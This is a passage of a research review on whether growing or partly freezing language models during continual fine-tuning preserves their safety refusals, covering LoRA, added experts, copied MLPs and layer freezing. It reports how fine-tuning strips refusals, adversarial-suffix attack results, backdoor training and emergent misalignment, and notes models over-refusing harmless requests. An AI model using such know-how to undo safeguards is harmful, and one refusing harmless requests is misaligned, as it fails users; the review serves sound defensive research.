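The position of the new blocks mattered even more. Putting all eight at the bottom of the network, below the frozen blocks, lowered the MMLU score to 23.1, slightly below guessing. The new blocks changed the input to everything above them, which made the 32 frozen blocks useless even though they were intact.

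To measure how much LLaMA Pro's ordinary behaviour had shifted, the researchers had it answer general questions from Alpaca and compared each token with the original model's predictions. The original model ranked LLaMA Pro's token first in 92.6% of positions, and second or third in another 6.8%. The two models agreed closely on average, but averaging over whole answers could hide a change in the few opening tokens that determine whether the model refuses.

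The experiment couldn't have shown such a change anyway, because LLaMA2-7B has no safety fine-tuning to lose. The team later trained all 40 blocks on about a million examples of instructions and answers to make an assistant, LLaMA Pro-Instruct, so the original blocks were frozen only during the first stage. A developer who wanted to protect refusal would need to do the safety training first and grow the model afterwards.

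### Extra experts

A mixture-of-experts model can grow by gaining another expert. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), the experts are alternative MLPs within each block, and the block computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i(x)\, M_i(x)$$

where $M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $p_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. The router holds one row of numbers for each expert. It scores an expert by multiplying its row by the token's features, keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and turns the scores into weights that add up to one.

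Shi and colleagues designed the system so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts with a frozen public model and adds a copy of its MLPs beside the originals. It then trains only the copy and the copy's row in the router. The original and the copy act as two experts. They are identical at first, so when both are active, their combined output matches the public model's as long as their weights add up to one. The developer later gathers all the new experts into one model. The developer can also delete an expert and its row, which could be useful for safety. For example, the researchers suggest keeping an expert trained on toxic text for research and leaving it out of public applications.

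In their full experiment, the developers added seven experts to a public model with seven billion weights and ran 31 tests, none of which measured refusal. The model's score on two mathematics tests rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and its MMLU score rose from 55.9 to 60.4. Its score on five question-answering tests fell from 58.8 to 53.2 when the developers only combined the experts, but recovered to 59.8 after they trained the router further on public data. The experts were the same in both cases, so the router alone caused the difference.

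A new expert can take weight from an old one without changing that expert or its row in the router. Suppose the router scores two experts at 2 and 0 for some token. It converts scores to weights exponentially, so the first expert gets 88% of the weight. Adding a third expert with a score of 3 reduces the first expert's share to 26%.

This problem gets worse as a model keeps growing. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) reports that existing methods focus on building experts and largely neglect the routing drift that new experts cause. Routers can also collapse onto a few experts, a risk that *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning* (2025) describes as especially serious in continual learning.

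Freezing everything outside the new experts may also prevent a chatbot from learning what it needs. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added experts to a model that had already had instruction training. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 with the shared input and output layers frozen and 46.4 with them trainable, compared with 19.6 for a model without the training. Their method, BAR, keeps the original MLPs frozen as one expert, but later stages of training change the shared layers, including attention for some experts. The different versions of those layers are then averaged, so switching off the new experts doesn't restore the original model.

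BAR is unusual among these designs because its developers measured safety, using the average score on five public tests where higher is better. The original model scored only 51.3. Each new expert started from MLPs without instruction training and was trained beside the frozen original. Together, the expert and the original scored 43.2 after training on mathematics alone, but 72.7 after training on mathematics mixed with general instructions. Pairs trained only on code or tool use scored higher than the original, so training on a new subject alone doesn't always reduce safety.

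The complete model, which also had an expert trained on safety data, scored 94.0. Training the original model on the same new subjects in sequence gave 93.1, so separate experts made little difference to safety. When the router could use only one expert per token, the score fell to 86.5, even though no weights had changed.

### Copying the MLP

LoRA adapters and added blocks contribute nothing to the model's output at first, so training has to build up their contribution from zero. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues, March 2026) instead starts with working copies of existing weights.

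An MLP has two matrices. The first, the up-projection, turns the input into a longer list of hidden units, and a non-linear function then acts on each unit. The second, the down-projection, combines the units into the output. The method duplicates every hidden unit and halves the weights that lead out of both copies:

$$\hat W^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} W^{(1)} & W^{(1)} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat W^{(2)} = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 W^{(2)} \\[2pt] \tfrac12 W^{(2)} \end{bmatrix}$$

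Take an MLP with two hidden units, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and one output:

$$y = v_1a_1 + v_2a_2$$

After growth it has four units. Each copy has the same incoming weights as its original, so it produces the same number, and the output is

$$\hat y = \tfrac12 v_1a_1 + \tfrac12 v_2a_2 + \tfrac12 v_1a_1 + \tfrac12 v_2a_2 = y$$

If $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 3$, $v_1 = 4$ and $v_2 = 2$, the old output is $4 + 6 = 10$ and the new one is $2 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 10$. The same holds for any number of units, and for $k$ copies if each copy gets $1/k$ of the original outgoing weight. The team found that two copies worked best.

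Suppose training then changes the outgoing weight of the first copied unit from 2 to −3. For the same input, the output becomes $2 + 3 - 3 + 3 = 5$, even though the original units and their halved outgoing weights have not changed.

Because of the halving, the frozen units supply only half of the MLP's old output, and the other half comes from the copies, whose weights training can change. Recovering the original model therefore requires both deleting the copies and doubling the frozen units' outgoing weights. In a LoRA layer, by contrast, the frozen matrix still supplies all of the old output, and the adapter adds to it.

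Adila and colleagues tested two ways of training the enlarged model:

- **G-Freeze** trains only the copies, in both matrices, and keeps all the original weights frozen. It is their default.
- **G-Train** trains the whole enlarged up-projection, including the original half, and freezes the down-projection. It is meant for harder tasks such as mathematics.

G-Train only partly isolates old skills, because it changes some of the weights they depend on. The researchers think this is safe because earlier evidence indicates that factual knowledge sits mainly in the down-projection. Even if that is right, we can infer little from it about refusal.

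Growing every layer adds about 60% to the model's original number of weights, while growing only around ten layers adds about 30%. The team chose those layers by first fine-tuning the ordinary model and picking the ones that changed most, so the smaller version needs an extra training run.

The experiments used Gemma3-1B, a Google model with about a billion weights, and were repeated on a version with four billion. The new tasks were English-to-French translation, judging whether one sentence follows from another, science questions and mathematics problems. On the first three, G-Freeze matched or outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. On mathematics, G-Train did better than G-Freeze.

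The team used a single test, WinoGrande, to measure what the model had kept. In this test, the model must choose which of two candidates an ambiguous part of a sentence refers to. G-Freeze's score changed by no more than about two points, however many layers grew. G-Train lost a little on the mathematics task as more layers grew. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or sentence judgement reduced the score to nearly zero.

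The model probably lost less knowledge than that collapse implies. Guessing between two options should give about 50%, so a score near zero suggests the model had stopped answering in the expected form. G-Freeze clearly prevented this failure, which is valuable, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it preserved everything the model knew. The paper's claim to have eliminated catastrophic forgetting rests on this one test of old skills.

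The researchers also examined the ten attention heads (small units within the attention part) that mattered most for a task. After G-Freeze training on sentence judgement, five of the original ten were still in the top ten, compared with two after ordinary fine-tuning. G-Freeze never changes attention weights, so the other five must have dropped out because the activity around them had changed.

Adila and colleagues did not measure refusal or any other safety behaviour. Whether G-Freeze would preserve a safety-tuned model's refusals is therefore unknown.

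In one of their comparisons, they added zero-initialised layers to the model, froze the original weights and trained only the new layers. This model also started out identical to the original, but that and the frozen weights were not enough to prevent a sharp fall in its WinoGrande score, which fell further as they added more layers. LLaMA Pro relies on the same principle but mostly kept its general skills. The difference may come from the training, since LLaMA Pro learned from 80 billion varied tokens in smaller steps, while this model learned one narrow task.

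### Does new learning need spare room?

A common argument for growth is that a model of fixed size has limited room, so new learning has to push out some of the old. Marek, Cho and colleagues tested this premise in *Forgetting in Language Models* (May 2026). They cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with six million weights could hold at most about 3 MB.

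The team pretrained one model of that size on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, which nearly used up its capacity. They then trained both on Spanish text and tracked how well they still predicted English. To reduce forgetting, they used a form of replay that penalized changes to the model's predictions on text it had generated. The model with spare capacity improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The nearly full model could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. It learned Spanish but forgot a lot of English with a weak penalty, and never reached the Spanish target with a strong one.

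The researchers also trained models of several sizes until they all predicted their pretraining text equally well. The larger ones then forgot less. The researchers conclude that a model can learn without forgetting only if it has enough capacity. But larger models still forgot without the penalty, and the penalty reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

Most of the models had 46 million weights or fewer, which is tiny by current standards. One experiment used 205 million and one used about a billion. Nearly all the tests involved a single new task, and the team inferred capacity from size and pretraining loss because they had no direct measure of it. They also chose each model's size before pretraining and never enlarged a trained model. Growth adds capacity, so the results give some reason to expect growth to help, but they don't test it.

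Trained on mathematical text with the same small steps, the 205-million-weight model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. In the legal-text experiment with LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, LoRA kept more general skill. Training only a small number of weights therefore does not reliably preserve a model's old abilities.

The billion-weight model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had already been trained to follow instructions. Marek and colleagues taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and checked how well it retained its earlier abilities with three tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. They did not check whether it still refused harmful requests.

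A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain much of the refusal that models lose. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 ordinary examples were enough to cause the loss, and ten safety examples were enough to repair it without any added capacity.

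## Do models still refuse when only added parameters are trained?

Models often refuse much less after only added parameters are trained. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, set out to remove a chat model's refusals and showed that training LoRA adapters on the frozen model can remove nearly all of them. The effect is less clear when the training data is ordinary and nobody is trying to remove refusals.

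Training fewer weights doesn't guarantee less damage to safety. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), models that read both images and text were less safe after LoRA training than after full fine-tuning on the same data. Once the researchers removed the unsafe examples, the two methods gave similar results. They attribute the difference to LoRA learning more readily from a small amount of data, including unsafe data.

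### Medicine, law and code in turn

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran the most detailed experiment with ordinary material. They adapted two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to medicine, then law, then programming. For each domain, they trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, with three passes through 5,000 examples. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

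Their safety score is an average of three test results:

$$\text{safety} = \frac{R + T + (100 - b)}{3}$$

$R$ is the percentage of 200 harmful HarmBench requests that the model refuses. $T$ is its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether it repeats common falsehoods, and $b$ is its bias score on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A separate domain score combines tests of medicine, law and programming. These are the Llama results after all three domains:

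| Method | Safety | Domain skill |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation with LoRA | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| LoRA with 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Plain LoRA lowered the model's safety score by 47.8 points. O-LoRA, which trains each new adapter to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, prevented only about a tenth of that loss. On Mistral, the score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 with plain LoRA, but only to 82.6 with SafeAnchor.

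The researchers later extended the Llama sequence to five domains:

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Under plain LoRA, the model lost 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points in the first three rounds. The losses then shrank, perhaps because the model had less left to lose. SafeAnchor lost about two points a round, with no sign of levelling off. At that rate, a model trained on a new domain every month would lose about 24 points in a year, although five rounds are too few to extrapolate from with much confidence.

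### How SafeAnchor works

SafeAnchor is a form of gradient projection. It leaves the original weights frozen, as plain LoRA does, and restricts how the adapters may change.

The program first looks for the directions in which a change to the adapter would most affect safe behaviour. It takes 500 examples of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. For each example it computes the gradient $g$ of the response's log-probability with respect to the adapter's weights, then averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

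$$F = \frac{1}{500} \sum g\,g^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues are the most sensitive directions. About eight of them per layer account for 90% of the total, although the adapter on a single attention matrix has 131,072 weights. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, the program changes each training gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ to

$$\tilde g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{new}} - V V^{\top} g_{\text{new}}$$

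If an adapter has only two weights and safety depends on the first, a gradient of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$, so training can change only the second weight.

In practice, the program restores part of the forbidden component on layers where safety seems less concentrated. It also penalises changes to the model's output probabilities on the 500 safety examples. After each domain, it tests refusal on 200 other harmful requests. If the refusal rate has dropped more than 5% below its starting value, the program trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety and domain examples. Before the next domain, it recalculates the sensitive directions and combines the new ones with the old.

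Guo, Wu and Yiu added these parts one at a time:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety | Domain skill |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| + find the directions, but don't use them | 44.2 | 62.5 |
| + strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| + relaxed projection in place of strict | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| + penalty on changed outputs | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| + testing and repair | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Strict projection alone accounts for 36.0 of the 41.6 points gained, and the repair step ran in only three of 15 rounds. Relaxing the projection raised safety as well as domain skill, which is odd because the relaxation allows some of the change that the method is meant to block. The researchers don't explain this result.

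When they calculated the directions once and never updated them, the full method's score fell from 85.2 to 80.1. Springer and colleagues' theory predicts that protection computed only at the start will be inadequate. In this experiment, the fixed protection worked less well than the updated version but still far better than none.

This method and plain LoRA used the same kind of adapter and froze the same original weights, but they ended 41.6 points apart. The difference came from controlling how the added weights changed, which protected safety.

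### What is in the safety score?

The size of these effects is less certain than the tables suggest, because the paper doesn't break the safety score down into its three parts. A score of 91.4 means the three parts add up to 274.2. Even if the original Llama refused every harmful request and showed no bias, it would still need 74.2 on TruthfulQA, which would be surprisingly high for a small model from 2023.

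Guo, Wu and Yiu give refusal rates without an attack only for SafeAnchor's repair checks. In the three rounds that needed repair, the rate averaged 86.2% before repair and 88.9% after. The clearest comparison of refusal alone comes from a test under attack, in which a program searched for a string of tokens that would make the model comply and added it to each of 100 harmful requests. After training on three domains, the plain LoRA model refused 31.2% of these requests, the O-LoRA model 34.8% and the SafeAnchor model 78.4%. The first two figures varied by almost four points between seeds, so O-LoRA's advantage over plain LoRA may be chance. The researchers don't report this test for the original model, so the loss of refusal under attack is unknown.

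These numbers do limit how much of the decline could have come from refusal. An attack should only make a model refuse less, so the plain LoRA model presumably refused at least 31.2% of harmful requests without one. Its refusal rate therefore fell by at most 68.8 points. But the safety score is an average of three parts, which together fell by $3 \times 47.8 = 143.4$ points. At least 74.6 of those points, more than half, must have come from truthfulness and bias. The score of 43.6 is therefore not a refusal rate, and the fall from 91.4 does not measure a fall in refusal alone.

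Mistral's starting score of 88.7 is also hard to reconcile with another team's result. To score that high, it must have refused at least 66.1% of the HarmBench requests, even if it was perfectly truthful and showed no bias. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a Mistral-7B-Instruct model on HarmBench before any further training and found an attack success rate (ASR) of 52.1%, so it refused at most 47.9%. The two teams used different judges and may have used different versions of the model, but the gap is large.

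Guo, Wu and Yiu calculate the repair rule's threshold from a starting refusal rate of 91.4%, which is also the starting value of the combined score. If the rule had monitored the combined score, no finished run could have ended below 86.8, because every repair succeeded. The average was 85.2, so the rule did not monitor that score. Either the refusal rate and the combined score happened to start at the same value, or the researchers used the wrong starting value.

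The ranking of the methods is more believable than the differences between their scores. The ranking is nearly the same under attack, where the test measures only refusal, and SafeAnchor beats plain LoRA by a wide margin on both measures.

### Refusal measured by itself

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide a cleaner measurement of refusal, since their main test counts only harmful responses. These are the results of their three-task sequences without protection:

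| Model | ASR before | Average ASR after three tasks | Range over six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% |

The three models lost very different amounts of safety, and Gemma still refused most harmful requests. The effect of a task also depended on what came before it. Science questions raised Llama's ASR to only 10.4% when they came first, but its ASR averaged 47.7% after sequences that ended with them. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that order hardly mattered. Their final scores for plain LoRA were between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders, but each score is an average of three tests and might hide larger swings in refusal.

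Safety can degrade even when the subject stays the same. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split one code task into three parts and trained on them in turn, the attack success rate rose by 22.9 points in Llama and 17.5 in Mistral. The sequence used 5,000 examples, a third as many as the mixed sequences.

Some of the lost refusals were of harmless requests. Llama originally refused 72.4% of the requests in OR-Bench-hard, which sound alarming but are harmless, and 12.3% after the unprotected sequences. Ordinary training seems to have made the model more compliant in general, which made it less safe but also more useful to people with legitimate questions.

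### Were the adapters merged?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado merged their adapters, but Guo, Wu and Yiu don't state what they did with theirs. Their algorithm initializes a set of adapter weights for each domain, which suggests a new adapter each time. But they report that the sensitive directions stayed similar from beginning to end, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions score close to 0. Adapters that each began with new random numbers would describe the same change to the model in different coordinates, so such high similarity would be unlikely. The researchers may have reused the same random numbers or carried one adapter through the whole sequence. If they carried one adapter through, the network stopped growing after the first domain and later training overwrote the adapter.

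Merging the adapters would not have changed the refusal results, since each layer's output is the same either way. It matters only to an operator who later wants to switch the adapters off.

### Which earlier learning did O-LoRA protect?

In Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment, O-LoRA protected only the adapters for earlier domains, not the original weights, which held Llama's safety training. The medical adapter was trained first, so O-LoRA had no earlier adapter to protect and amounted to plain LoRA. O-LoRA then kept the legal adapter out of the medical adapter's directions, and the code adapter out of the directions of both.

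The experiment therefore shows that keeping new tasks separate from one another does little to preserve refusal. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer put the safety training in the first adapter, froze it and kept later adapters separate from it.

Two studies come close to that arrangement. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers trained adapters for Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests, then continued training the same adapters on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The refusal rate on the AdvBench collection fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with ordinary refusal training, and from 67.7% to 34.2% with the paper's method, NEST. The original weights stayed frozen throughout, but the refusals had been trained into the adapters, which the mathematics training could change.

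*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) also trains a safety adapter first, but then lets the new task change only part of it. It freezes the adapter's matrix $A$ at random values. For each task, it does a trial run, finds the 10% of weights in $B$ that end up largest, resets $B$ and trains only those weights. Plain LoRA lost much of its safety training when then trained on language-understanding tasks, while the restricted adapter kept most of it.

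This is parameter isolation inside a single adapter, but it is incomplete because Zhang and colleagues did not prevent training on the new task from changing safety weights. They report that the weights selected for different tasks overlap by about 1% on average. If that means 1% of all the weights in $B$, two random selections of 10% would overlap just as much, and training on the new task could still change about a tenth of the safety weights.

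Zhang and colleagues also considered a design closer to a growing network, in which a separate safety adapter is merged with each task adapter. They warn that merging may not be enough for applications that need strong safety guarantees, and recommend starting each task adapter's training from the safety adapter.

### Models that also read images

The pattern extends to multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs* (CVPR, 2026), Wang, Che and colleagues gave safety training to LLaVA-v1.5, a model with seven billion weights. They then used LoRA to tune it on six image tasks in turn, including driving scenes, photo captions and science questions, and merged the LoRA weights into the model after tuning.

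Average ASR over three safety tests rose from 2.86% to 42.56%. The increase was largest on requests that pair a harmless image with an unsafe instruction, where ASR rose from 0.18% to 76.88%. ASR reached about 25% on each of the other two tests.

| Method | Average ASR, ordinary data | Average ASR, 0.1% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential LoRA | 42.56% | 58.22% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 42.35% | 59.45% |
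| Safe Delta | 5.02% | 24.26% |
| Harmonious Parameter Adaptation (HPA) | 4.75% | 7.22% |

Elastic weight consolidation made no useful difference. The two successful methods edit the weights after training. Safe Delta keeps the weight changes that help the new task most relative to how much they reduce safety. HPA, the researchers' own method, estimates which columns of each weight matrix matter most to safety and resets 5–15% of the columns to their old values. It also removes the part of the remaining update that is parallel to the old weights.

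On ordinary data, HPA and plain LoRA preserved safety about equally well. HPA did better when one training example in a thousand was harmful, which could easily happen in data that a company collects from users. It also retained more of the earlier image tasks. But HPA restores some of a model's weights after training has changed them, so its success is evidence for protecting safety-related weights and provides little evidence about growth.

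### Added experts

Morrison and colleagues' work on added experts comes closest to testing refusal in a network that grows by whole components. In one experiment, they placed a new mathematics expert beside the frozen original and trained it on mathematics alone. This isolates the new parts fairly well, since the attention layers were also frozen, though the input and output layers were not. The model's HarmBench score, reported here so that higher is safer, fell from 52.8 to 32.2 even though the frozen original was still present.

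By contrast, an expert trained only on code raised the HarmBench score to 61.9, and one trained only on tool use raised it to 89.1. But with the tool-use expert, the model's score on a test of harmless requests fell from 100 to 62.8, so it had apparently become reluctant to answer both harmful and harmless requests.

The researchers then mixed general instructions into each expert's training and added the experts one at a time:

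| Experts beside the original | HarmBench (higher is safer) | Harmless requests (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Mathematics | 62.5 | 98.8 |
| + code | 59.4 | 98.8 |
| + tool use | 62.8 | 98.8 |
| + safety | 90.0 | 88.0 |

Unlike in the LoRA sequences, safety didn't decline steadily as the model grew. But the experiment is a weak test of whether growth preserves refusal, because the original model refused so little to begin with and its attention layers weren't kept frozen. The large gain in safety came from an expert trained on safety data, which also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

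None of these results shows which experts handled the harmful requests, so we don't know whether the router sent those requests to less safe experts. Kim and colleagues tracked routing, but in models whose experts were there from the start. In their main experiments, they put LoRA adapters only on the attention layers, so the experts and routers were not updated. For OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion weights, the adapters amounted to about 0.015% of the total.

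The routing of harmful requests drifted even though the experts and router were frozen, because the attention layers supply the router's input features. In OLMoE, the drift was greatest in the upper layers after training on conversation summaries with some harmful examples mixed in. Freezing the experts and router is therefore not enough to keep harmful requests on their old path if anything below the router can change.

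Routing is probably not the whole explanation. *RASET* (2026) reports that routers choose experts mainly by topic and that a model can switch from refusing to complying with little change in which experts it uses.

### Added blocks and columns

There is even less evidence for other kinds of growth. A search found no refusal test of *LLaMA Pro*'s design, which trains new blocks between frozen ones. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design to add the alignment itself. It copies the model's first layer, inserts the copy so that the output is initially unchanged, and trains only that new layer on human preferences. This keeps the preference training in one layer, but doesn't establish whether it would survive if the model later learned something else.

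A search for refusal tests on progressive columns also found none. It found SafeAnchor and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which applies continual-learning methods to safety but has no experiment with columns. None of the studies described above tests a dynamically expandable network (DEN) either. The claim that a progressive network would keep a language model's refusals therefore rests on the design's guarantee for the old column, not on direct measurements of the enlarged system's behavior.

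## Does freezing the parts that carry refusal keep it intact?

The designs covered so far froze the whole original model and added something new, which could then override it. Another approach freezes only the parts of the network that carry refusal and trains the rest, without adding anything. If refusal depends on a small part of the network, this should protect refusal and leave most of the model free to learn. PackNet isolates weights similarly, but it switches later weights off when it runs an old task. Here every weight stays on for every request, so the frozen weights are used together with weights that have changed.

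The results seem to conflict. Freezing two-thirds of a model's weights barely slowed the loss of refusal in one experiment, but freezing the bottom six layers kept refusal nearly intact in another.

### Freezing scattered weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat that matter for refusal and little else. They ran the model on harmful requests paired with its own refusals and gave each weight $w$ the score

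$$I(w) = \text{average of } \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They scored the weights again on ordinary instructions. From the weights that ranked high for safety, they then dropped those that also ranked high for ordinary use.

Less than 3% of the weights remained. Setting these to zero raised the attack success rate (ASR) far above its starting point under all conditions, and close to 100% under some, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. When the researchers removed the top safety weights, including the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%. Many of the weights that refusal uses most are therefore also needed for other tasks.

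Wei and colleagues then froze growing numbers of the top safety weights and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca examples. They tested the fine-tuned models on 100 harmful requests and counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
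| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Even the smallest frozen set is over three times as large as the sparse one and probably contains it. Freezing that set preserved one refusal in 100 after training on ten examples and none after training on 100 examples. Removing these weights destroys refusal, but keeping them unchanged is not enough to preserve it. Freezing two-thirds of the weights helped after ten examples, perhaps only because the model had fewer weights left to train.

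Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) later got a better result from the same basic idea. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems. Freezing the weights most important to safety lowered the average ASR from 20.8% to 9.2%, while mathematics accuracy fell only from 41.2% to 40.4%. The average covers plain harmful requests and three kinds of disguised ones. Even with nothing frozen, the model refused every plain request after the mathematics training, so the whole improvement came from the disguised ones.

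How researchers choose the weights also seems to matter. In the same study, an earlier method called SN-Tune, which protects at most 1% of the weights, led to a higher ASR than ordinary fine-tuning in all six chat models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ASR was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing so few weights is unlikely to do that much harm by itself, so another difference in how the two models were trained may be responsible.

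### New pathways or lost inputs?

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways that bypass the frozen weights. They took this hypothesis from earlier work and did not test it directly.

Refusal may also weaken because the inputs to the frozen weights change. A frozen weight multiplies the number that reaches it, and that number comes from earlier layers that are still changing. Suppose a frozen weight of 2 receives a 3 when the request is harmful, and so adds 6 to the score for refusing. If training changes the earlier layers so that the weight receives only 0.5, it adds 1. The old pathway has lost most of its input, but no new one has formed. In a true bypass, the weight would still receive 3 and add 6, but newly trained weights would add more than 6 to the score for complying.

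Researchers could tell these apart by recording what the frozen weights contribute on harmful requests before and after training. A much smaller contribution would point to lost input. If the contribution is intact and the model complies anyway, something else is overriding it. They could then look for the bypass by restoring the other weights to their old values, one group at a time. If restoring one small group brought refusal back but restoring the others did not, that group would be a good candidate for the bypass.

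The closest evidence comes from a method that constrains internal features rather than freezing weights. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad advice in one field, such as finance, and tried to stop the bad behaviour from spreading beyond that field, which is called emergent misalignment.

First, they compared the original model with a misaligned copy and listed the internal features that differed most. They kept a feature only if strengthening its effect made the original model misbehave and reversing that effect made the misaligned copy behave better. During new training, they penalised changes in those features in the harmful direction. For features that rise with misalignment, the loss is

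$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{old}}$ its strength in a frozen copy of the original. A mirrored term covers features that fall with misalignment. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves the wrong way, so other changes are free.

The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six fields. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.1% relative to unpenalised training. But when training continued for much longer, misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied internal activity between models to trace where in the network it came back, and found signs that other features or layers had begun to produce it.

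This supports the idea that training can get around a constraint, and shows that a short test can miss the problem. However, the model was trained on bad advice, so every step pushed it towards the behaviour the penalty was meant to contain. Ordinary data doesn't push directly against refusal, so training on it might get around the constraint more slowly or not at all.

### Freezing whole layers

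Zheng and colleagues, who argue that much forgetting is a failure to use knowledge that survives, proposed freezing the bottom layers of the network, including the part that turns tokens into numbers. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the ten "obedient agent" examples and measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

| Layers frozen | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.80% |
| Bottom 3 | 79.61% |
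| Bottom 6 | 1.15% |

The bottom six of the model's 32 layers, which are frozen, hold about 19% of the weights in its blocks, far less than the two-thirds that Wei and colleagues froze. But these layers are frozen in full and nothing that feeds them can change, so their output for a given input stays exactly the same, as it does in a progressive network's frozen column. The other 26 layers can still change, so the final answer may change too.

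Zheng and colleagues chose the bottom layers because changes there affect everything above. In a simplified network with $L$ layers, they show that the final output can shift by at most

$$L\,\varepsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\lVert X^0\rVert$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how much training changes each layer, $\delta$ limits the size of each layer's weights and $X^0$ is the input. Each trainable layer contributes one equal term to this limit. Freezing six of 32 layers removes six terms and lowers the limit by 19%, which is much too little to explain a fall from 99.80% to 1.15%. The theory gives a reason to expect some benefit, but not one this large.

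A low jailbreak rate also doesn't show that the model learned its new identity. If freezing six layers kept the ten examples from having much effect, refusal would survive simply because the fine-tuning had barely changed the model. Zheng and colleagues don't offer the method as a defence against jailbreaks.

Their other experiments show more clearly how freezing affects new learning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned eight instruction tasks in turn, and freezing six layers raised its final average score from 47.4 to 51.9. These tasks resembled what the model could already do. When it was trained on ten batches of new facts, freezing six layers lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%, while freezing one layer, and only after the first batch, raised it to 70.9%. The best setting for new facts therefore froze much less of the model than the setting that preserved refusal.

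Another method, SPPFT, freezes a band of middle layers that its developers identified as safety layers and trains the rest. They tested it by training on ordinary instructions and on backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when it sees a hidden trigger. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a harsher test, training on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Afterward, the small model gemma-2b-it refused 1–9% of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 12–19% with SPPFT. Freezing a band of the same width elsewhere resulted in 4–15% refusal and beat SPPFT in one of three runs.

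That control is important because freezing any part of a network may reduce the damage by limiting how much the model can learn. In this test, freezing the safety layers helped only slightly, and little of that benefit depended on choosing those layers rather than others.

In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the band didn't bring refusals back either, but it did reduce the share of responses flagged by Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful content. Freezing the matched band didn't reduce that share, so the choice of layers had some effect on how harmful the answers were, but not on whether the model refused. The unfrozen layers also changed more, on average, than when every layer could train. We would expect this if they were compensating for the frozen ones, but larger changes alone don't prove that a bypass formed.

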